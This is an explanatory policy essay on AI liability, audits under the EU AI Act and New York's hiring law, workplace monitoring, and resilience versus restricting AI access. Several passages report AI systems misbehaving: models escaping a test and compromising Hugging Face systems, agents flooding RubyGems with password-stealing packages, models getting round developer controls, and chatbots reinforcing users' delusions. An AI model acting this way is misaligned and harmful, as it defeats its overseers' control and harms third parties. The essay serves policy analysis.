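The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not give anyone a claim under it, so the women whom the promotion tool rejected or a visitor whose face the vacuum cleaner recognised would have to rely on other laws.

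In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have made some of those claims easier. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. One committee of the European Parliament had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

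### The records that lawsuits need

Liability also encourages surveillance, because somebody has to prove what the machine did. Under the Directive, a company whose product cannot keep a legally required log faces a presumption against it. Companies that need not keep logs may do so anyway, as evidence to rebut a presumption. Victims generally have up to ten years after a product goes on the market to sue, and up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise keeping records for years, far longer than OpenAI normally keeps deleted chats.

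Lawsuits can also expose people other than the company being sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to his former girlfriend's lawyers. She had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT fed the man's delusions and generated false clinical reports that he spread among her family and friends.

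This was a modest intrusion on most items of the surveillance checklist. It concerned one man, followed a specific complaint and gave a few lawyers access to his conversations. The order to preserve deleted chats in the New York Times copyright case was much broader.

Keeping the record on the device would reduce surveillance. Many cars have a recorder that saves data from the seconds around a crash, and American federal law treats that data as the owner's. A vacuum cleaner could store its movements, without pictures, and overwrite them daily. An owner with a burnt curtain could give the record to a court, and nobody else would see it. This doesn't work when the owner is the wrongdoer, because they can delete the record.

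### American courts and chatbots

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability does not cover software because software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead.

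Lawyers disagree about what that ruling settled. Winston & Strawn, in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), reads it as treating the app as a product where the defect lies in its design. Arnold & Porter, in an article on Mondaq, thinks it left the question open, and adds that courts have not adopted any general duty for AI companies. The case settled before the court reached the merits.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits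 Piling Up at OpenAI*). That charge does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Claimants may be able to win without product liability. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, though the court declined to extend product liability to them, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes.

The effect on privacy depends on what a company can be liable for. If the fault is in the design, the company can fix the model once without learning about individual users. Other claims concern what the company knew about one person. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, includes negligent entrustment, the rule that applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replies that it could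 not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A company that is liable only for what it actually knew is safer not looking at users' conversations. If courts also hold it liable for what it should have known, it is safer reading all of them and reporting anything doubtful, as banks do with transactions. Claims over a product's design avoid both problems, so they are the better way to hold AI companies liable wherever the design contributed to the harm.

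Senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). President Trump's executive order against state AI rules does not stop people from suing (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, 2026).

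### Paying for what others do with open weights

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, a stranger trains away its refusals and shares the new version, and someone else uses that version to attack a hospital's computers. The attacker and the stranger may be impossible to find, but the hospital's patients could still find the developer.

One argument for making the developer pay is that it could have prevented the harm. Developers know that people train refusals out of models. Before release, they can test a version adapted for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and they can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. A developer that expects to pay for damage will do more of this work, and nobody has to monitor users. Similarly, European law already holds that a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a hacker exploited a weakness in it.

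On the other side, the developer cannot repair or withdraw copies of a model it has released, and it earns nothing from most of them. A carmaker can raise its prices to cover the cost of accidents, but the developer of a free model cannot. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to blame a toolmaker for a stranger's crime. Proving that the model contributed to the harm would be hard too, because a model run locally leaves no record with any company, and the attacker might have succeeded with a different model or a search engine.

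Strict liability might also increase surveillance. Developers that feared ruinous claims would stop publishing weights and offer only hosted models, which keep logs. Gladstein's dissident would lose her private assistant because of what other people had done. Claims would also fall mainly on developers that courts can reach, which may not include Chinese ones.

Lawmakers have divided responsibility for modified models in different ways. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have kept developers responsible for modified versions of the largest models unless the modification took an enormous amount of computing. The EU's Directive instead treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially as the manufacturer of the new version. The original maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose afterwards. The Directive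 works well against a company that sells a modified model, but it probably doesn't cover someone who shares one for free.

Negligence at the time of release seems the fairest basis for claims against the original developer. A court would ask whether the developer had tested the model with its safeguards removed, and whether the model added much to what people could already download. A university that published a weak model with ordinary care would face little legal risk, unlike a company that skipped the testing on a very strong one. But an engineered epidemic could cost trillions, more than almost any developer could pay. By Shavell's second test, which considers whether the responsible party could pay for the full harm, governments should not rely on lawsuits for that risk and should require the safety testing before anyone publishes the weights.

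## Audits of companies and workplaces

In an audit, someone from outside checks whether an organisation is following a rule, usually by examining some of its records or testing its equipment. If a promotion tool is biased against women, an inspector who compares several hundred of its decisions can probably detect the bias, which a rejected woman can't see from her own case alone.

An auditor examines a sample of records, on an agreed date or after a complaint, and reports on the organisation rather than on its customers or staff. This usually involves much less surveillance than continuous monitoring, which collects everything as it happens in case some of it matters later. The sample may still include people's emails or job applications.

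### How many records an inspector has to read

If 5% of the decisions a firm makes with AI break a rule, an inspector who checks 59 decisions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Each decision has a 95% chance of following the rules, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

The size of the firm hardly affects the inspector's chance of finding a bad record, which is 95.2% with a million decisions on file and 95.6% with a thousand. The chance is slightly higher at the smaller firm because each clean record she sets aside does more to raise the share of bad ones among those left. At the larger firm she reads 0.006% of the files.

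How common the violations are matters a great deal. For a 95% chance of finding one, she needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of decisions that break the rule),

which is roughly three divided by that share.

| Share of decisions that break the rule | Records to read |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If exactly one decision in a million broke the rule, an auditor would have to read 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random audits are good at finding repeated violations but nearly useless for finding single ones. A manager who asks the office AI assistant just once which team members sound resentful will almost certainly go undetected, and so will someone who asks once for help with a pathogen.

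A firm can also pass the check despite many violations. If it broke the rule in 10,000 of a million decisions, it would have a 55% chance of passing a check of 59 randomly chosen ones. The inspector has to choose the records herself, from a complete list. She can test whether the list is complete by comparing the number of logged decisions with the number of applications the firm received.

Detecting bias requires a different calculation, because no single record shows it. The promotion tool approves 70% of men and 60% of equally qualified women, so the inspector needs the records of about 350 men and 350 women for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. She needs to know each candidate's sex, qualifications and result, but not their names.

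### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists several kinds, including software that sorts CVs or manages workers. Makers must design these systems to log events automatically and must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out duties for the company that uses the system. The company must have competent people oversee the system, and it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A company worried about lawsuits might keep them for years. Before using the system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell job applicants if the system helps to make decisions about them.

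These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. One reason was that the standards bodies had not produced the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2025.

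A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new copies. This gives a company with a nearly finished hiring tool a good reason to launch it by November 2027. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

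National market-surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU law, have had powers over AI systems since August 2026. The text of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. According to another firm, activeMind.legal, they can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have not settled the question. General product law also lets them buy goods under a cover identity and take them apart, which is enough to check whether a robot vacuum cleaner recognises faces.

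The July amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems built by the company that developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. They may use what they collect only to enforce the AI Act. Other employers that use such a system remain under their national authority.

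### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with software to have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate.

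In *Null Compliance* (2024), the best-known study of how employers responded to the law, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after it took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Employers across the city published only 19 audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

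Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. The promotion tool's ratio would be 0.86 (60 divided by 70), so it would look acceptable too. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 would still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the figure, though it might be breaking other laws.

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, a public auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's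 complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the careless reading. The department took the 32 from lists of firms known to have published an audit, so it checked companies that had made some effort and none that had hidden their software. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but refused to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why so few people complained. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread violations. But because it relies on complaints, most of which may never reach it, it would be unlikely to have such evidence even if violations were common.

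### Rules that let firms decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's decision. If two employers use the same program, the law may therefore cover only the one that says it gives the score the most weight.

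An employer that hasn't published an audit might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might also have done an audit and withheld a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is how *Null Compliance* got its title. So the students could count the employers that had complied, but not those that had broken the law.

The employers with the most to hide gain the most from deciding that they are exempt. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the chance of paying it is tiny. Publishing evidence of bias could bring a discrimination suit that costs far more.

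The same weakness appears in other rules. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", a term it defines with other kinds of AI in mind. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* compares two cases from 2026. OpenAI told the AI Office after its models broke out of a test in July and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. LawAI recommends that California's similar law list events anyone can recognise, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not they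 cause harm.

The EU has a partial remedy for high-risk systems. A maker that believes its hiring tool falls outside the high-risk category has to write down why and enter the tool in an EU database, and the authorities can ask for the reasons. The July amendments shortened the entry but still require it. Some makers will ignore the database, but inspectors can also make random checks. If 5% of unregistered employers secretly used such a tool, visits to 59 of them, chosen at random, would very probably catch at least one. New York could get most of the same benefit by making every large employer declare whether it uses software to rank applicants, which would reveal nothing about the applicants.

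### When the employer does the watching

Rules on workplace AI make employers responsible for how their staff use it, and the easiest way for an employer to show that staff followed the rules is to record them. Suppose a firm approves one AI assistant and forbids managers to use it to judge anyone's mood. To prove compliance, the firm logs everyone's prompts. Some staff prefer other chatbots, so it scans browsers and network traffic for those. A few still paste text into them, so it starts recording keystrokes or screens. The firm now monitors all its workers to enforce a rule meant to protect them from their managers.

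The duty to have people oversee AI can also lead employers to monitor those people. An employer that wants to prove its recruiters really check the software's recommendations may record how long each recruiter looks at each CV and how often they disagree with the software.

Employers can already buy software that monitors how staff use AI. Microsoft's Purview, for example, lets them search what staff typed into Microsoft's Copilot assistant and detect visits to other companies' AI sites. Employers have reason to worry, because staff do paste confidential material into public chatbots. In IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, one in five reported a breach involving unapproved AI.

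Workplace monitoring was common by 2025. In a survey that year by Britain's Chartered Management Institute, about a third of managers said their organisation monitored staff's online activity on work devices, and about one in seven said it recorded or reviewed staff's screens. The OECD surveyed managers in six countries and found that roughly 90% of American firms, 79% of European ones and 40% of Japanese ones used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. These figures are harder to interpret because they include tools that only draw up rotas.

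A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, which combined 94 samples of workers, found that electronic monitoring increased stress and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers reacted better when employers were open about monitoring and collected less data. Most of this research predates chatbots. Logging prompts could well be worse, because they show what an employee doesn't understand or is afraid to ask a colleague.

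Monitoring can also push employees to hide their AI use. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than half of the employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. The survey doesn't show that monitoring caused this, but an employee who expects trouble can easily switch to a chatbot on a personal phone, where the employer can't see it.

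European law sets some limits on workplace monitoring. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for software that took regular screenshots and counted minutes without typing or mouse movement as idle time. German employers must get the agreement of the works council, which represents staff, before they introduce technology that can monitor behaviour. A regulator could help by stating that an employer meets its duty if it sets the assistant to refuse forbidden requests, deletes logs after six months and opens an individual's log only after a specific complaint.

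### Checking a company with little personal data

An inspector can test whether an AI office assistant judges people's moods by asking it to do so with a few invented emails. She would learn more from a refusal than from reading thousands of real messages.

Test cases work for hiring too. In the early 2000s the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than similar ones with Black-sounding names. With hiring software, an inspector can submit hundreds of pairs in an afternoon, changing only the name, and no real applicant is involved. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a related method, which flags individual decisions for a human reviewer. A threshold set too low flags more decisions than reviewers can check. The paper reports that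 the threshold needs adjusting for each employer, because one tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another.

Inspectors can use company-wide totals to decide which firms to investigate. According to NYC CLC, New York City's trade union federation, the city's department found that half of employees entitled to paid sick leave use at least one day a year, so an employer whose staff take almost none is very probably breaking the law. This check requires one number per employer. A firm that says people read every application but rejects thousands within a minute of receiving them probably deserves a visit too. Software suppliers could also give inspectors lists of the employers that bought their hiring tools, without naming any applicants.

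Checking a tool for bias can require sensitive data, because nobody can tell whether it treats disabled applicants worse without knowing who is disabled. The July amendments let companies use such data to look for bias only if synthetic or anonymous data won't work. Companies must restrict who sees it, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a sample would miss. If a recruiter tells an inspector that the firm deletes its logs on Fridays, the inspector knows which firm to visit and what to look for, and nobody has to search the other firms. EU law forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report breaches of the AI Act, and an employer that dismisses someone after a report must prove that the report was not the reason. Staff can go straight to the authorities, and in November 2025 the AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports.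 Since January 2026 California has protected some safety staff at the largest AI developers. An accuser can be mistaken or malicious, so a report should lead to an inspection and not directly to a fine.

Workers can't report software they don't know about, so the AI Act's duty to notify them is more useful than it looks. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints under Local Law 144 as of mid-2024.

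### What inspectors miss

Employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor who finds fault may not get hired again. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. This makes it easier for them to be lenient. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judge that no American agency is well placed to do the audits itself, and that ensuring private auditors are independent and accurate is "notoriously difficult".

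In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI regulators could copy the scheme without collecting more information about anyone.

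A company may also follow the rules only while it is being inspected. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on when they detected an official emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and Volkswagen was caught after researchers measured its cars there. An employer could set its hiring software to follow the rules in the week of an announced inspection. Unannounced visits help, as does comparing the software's results on test cases with its logs from ordinary months.

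There will never be enough inspectors to visit every company. According to *Worker Protection Metrics*, published by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the department's labour office had 13 investigators at the end of 2025. It counted 2,494 complaints about workers' rights that year, or about 190 for each investigator. For small firms, most of the checking therefore has to happen at their software suppliers.

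Checking suppliers won't catch a bakery owner who pastes eight job applications into a local model on a laptop and asks which candidate to hire. No supplier knows about it, there may be no log, eight applicants are far too few to show bias statistically, and nobody else works in the office who could report it. The AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI at home for private purposes, so inspectors have no duties to enforce against them.

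## Accepting wide access and strengthening defences

Because no inspector will see what the bakery owner types into a local model, some people conclude that governments should mostly stop trying to control who has capable AI and instead make its misuse less harmful. This approach is called resilience, and the alternative, limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, is called non-proliferation.

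### Why control at the source may buy little

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject policies built around a superintelligence that escapes human control.

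Narayanan and Kapoor object to non-proliferation partly on practical grounds. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, criminals can ignore licences, and inspecting data centres achieves less as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a government determined to keep AI scarce would need "increasingly draconian measures".

They also think a society is fragile if its main defence is that only a few companies have powerful models, because a single theft of weights or a cheaper training method could suddenly remove that defence. Having few models is also a weakness because a flaw in one affects every product that relies on it. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows.

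Control at the source can also reduce users' privacy, because a company that tries to prevent misuse inside the model has a reason to learn more about each user. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a chatbot that reads a person's web searches to judge whether a request is malicious. Checking who buys a dangerous material does not require access to the buyer's searches.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) questions how much governments gain by keeping AI scarce. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so stopping a country from getting its first bomb achieves a great deal. AI becomes useful more gradually, and a months-old model is good enough for most purposes, including most crimes. Export controls on chips can still give a government some time, but it then has to decide how to use it.

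### What a few months are good for

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and gave three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of a harm that has not happened yet. It is more extraordinary still if a gentler measure would deal with the risk.
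- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The June order against Fable and Mythos had all three. It responded to a demonstration rather than an attack, it fell on Anthropic and its customers, and it came in a secret letter. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose all controls. They consider export controls on chips modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

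They put that time at a few months at most, while measurements by Epoch AI and AISI suggest four to ten months. Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in hospital software in January, and open-weight models can find it in June. A hospital that installs the fix in February is safe, but one that takes a year is exposed from June until the following January. Installing the fix a month sooner would shorten that period as much as delaying the open models by a month, and a hospital that sped up its repairs would also fix the next flaw sooner.

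If a government tries to make the delay permanent instead, it will have to restrict more and more. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to restrict open-weight models and public access to capable hosted models first, and then the publication of research. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where the controls would stop. They also point out that governments had to build the nuclear regime only once, whereas AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses.

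The weak point of their plan is that it depends on a lot of government work. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and somebody has to warn thousands of hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this, and that restricting a few companies is tempting partly because the president can do it alone. If nobody carries out the resilience policy, people will have open access and no better defences.

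### Punishing the act and checking the payment

Rules on outcomes, which apply whatever tool the offender used, are the simplest to enforce at the point of harm. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covers people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. To enforce the first draft, police would have had to look for forbidden pages and the people who posted them, whereas under the final law they can start with a suspected crime.

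Fraud can be stopped even after a local model has written the fraudster's script, because the victim still has to send the money. British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the two differ. Since October 2024, British payment firms have also had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000. The sender's firm and the receiver's firm each pay half, so both have a reason to stop suspicious transfers.

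These checks do watch people, since banks examine the payments of millions of honest customers and may question or delay some of them. But the bank already has the payment details, and it learns nothing about what anyone asked an AI model. The checks work equally well against a fraudster who wrote the script by hand.

### Repairing software

Defending computers requires even less surveillance of people, because most of the work involves examining programs rather than their users. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, and in its early years teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, installing fixes faster and paying outsiders to report flaws.

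Kapoor and Narayanan argue that automated tools, which anyone could download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems and could test them first. Language models add to this capability, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are at real risk. They recommend testing such systems by attacking them with AI, and paying people to find flaws beyond technology companies' products.

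Hospitals and schools often run old equipment that is hard to replace, so finding a flaw does not mean it will be fixed. Public money for technicians would probably protect patients better than a rule against local models, and it would not require inspecting home computers.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biological attacks have a useful chokepoint because companies make DNA to order. A laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company posts back the molecules. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from DNA ordered this way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how, a few years later, companies voluntarily began using software to compare orders with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the supplier can ask who the customer is and what the material is for.

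On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, sets out the main rules, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
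- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) and keep records for at least eight years.
- The screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve.
- The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
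- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

Screening DNA orders means monitoring buyers of DNA, most of whom work in laboratories and already give a name and address for delivery. If suppliers received a million orders a year and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, they would raise 1,000 false alarms, or about four per working day, and a laboratory can usually document its work. The same error rate among 1.2 billion AI users would wrongly flag about 1.2 million people, many of whom could offer only their word in their defence.

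Screening DNA orders also involves surveillance. A list of sequences can reveal a company's unpublished research, the FBI receives some customers' names, and the eight-year retention period is far longer than OpenAI normally keeps a deleted chat. But a DNA order reveals much less about someone's private life than a conversation does.

The policy has large gaps, several of which scientists describe in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could buy pieces from several suppliers, each too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules stop at the US border, that people can alter DNA without synthesising it, and that many machines already in laboratories have no such lock. Manufacturers are encouraged to buy the old machines back but do not have to.

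Privately funded laboratories and individuals are also outside the rules. NTI wants Congress to cover all suppliers by combining two bipartisan bills. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026), an open letter published in June, also called for a legal requirement. Even the current policy came 15 months late, and the agency that has to test the screening software may not get the funding it needs.

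Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, without waiting for a treaty.

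Screening cannot stop every attack, and it does nothing about natural epidemics. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help with both. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise covers detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and recovering from them, as well as prevention. Detection need not identify anyone, since a laboratory can find a virus in a town's sewage without learning which residents are infected.

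### If anyone could destroy a city

All these defences assume that attackers need something other people can check, or that society can recover from an attack. The strongest argument against relying on resilience is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers what would happen if neither assumption held.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. The argument then goes like this:

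1. A few people would use such a weapon even if it cost them their lives. Bostrom thinks there is plausibly more than one such person in a million, which would be over 8,000 in a world of 8 billion.
2. Secrecy would fail, because other scientists would make the same discovery or somebody would publish it.
3. The materials would be everywhere, so nobody could control the supply.
4. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die.
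5. States would therefore have to catch almost every attacker during the preparations, which means watching everyone.
6. A single country that refused to do this could endanger all the others, so someone would need the power to make it comply.

Bostrom illustrates the fifth step with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Neither encryption nor a local AI model would protect anyone from this surveillance, because the cameras could see the screen.

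He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require remarkable accuracy. With 8,000 plotters, it would mean 800,000 wrongful arrests among 8 billion people, or an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector in the example of 1.2 billion AI users has an error rate ten times as high.

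Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone else more cautious and conventional. A world government could become a single point of failure if extremists captured it. Even a system kept on standby would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever wanted to switch it on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, but gives no opinion on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. He also says nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

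The argument is convincing about the imagined weapon, but whether it applies to AI depends mostly on the third step. An engineered virus requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so governments can still intervene without watching everyone. Bostrom recommends better customer checks in biotechnology, background checks for some laboratory staff and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want restrictions on dangerous materials. The two sides disagree about what to do if such measures fail.

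### Attacks that cost less than the defence

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, expect defences to fail. They think AI will probably help create at least one weapon, possibly a biological one, that is cheap to use and too difficult to defend against. After one successful release of a virus, defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people.

They add that defenders can lose for a while even if they win in the end. It may be possible to secure all important computer systems eventually, but AI could become able to attack them before anyone has finished securing them. This is a good objection to the idea that defences will keep up by themselves. The stronger claim, that an unstoppable weapon is overwhelmingly likely, relies on what they expect superintelligence to invent, such as advanced nanotechnology. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon have much less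 reason to accept that claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They think three of the groups, which include early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. The fourth includes releasing open models, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still favour releasing open models cautiously, but want governments to be ready to change course.

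### How much AI already helps an attacker

The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much AI helps one person do mass harm, how quickly defences improve, and whether society could recover from a failure. The answers differ for biology and computers.

The best experiment on AI help in biology is reassuring but already old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the set. A trial of that size could miss a small benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having passed the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons.

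The evidence on hacking is much more worrying. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost with the newer model was $168. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. But until April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people could be running similarly capable models on their own servers in the first half of 2027.

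Organisations can recover from most computer security failures. A hospital can restore its records from backups, although patients may suffer or die in the meantime, and a bank can refund stolen money. Wide access combined with heavy spending on defence is therefore a reasonable policy for most hacking and fraud, provided that governments actually spend the money. This reasoning does not extend to an attack that shut down power across a continent for weeks.

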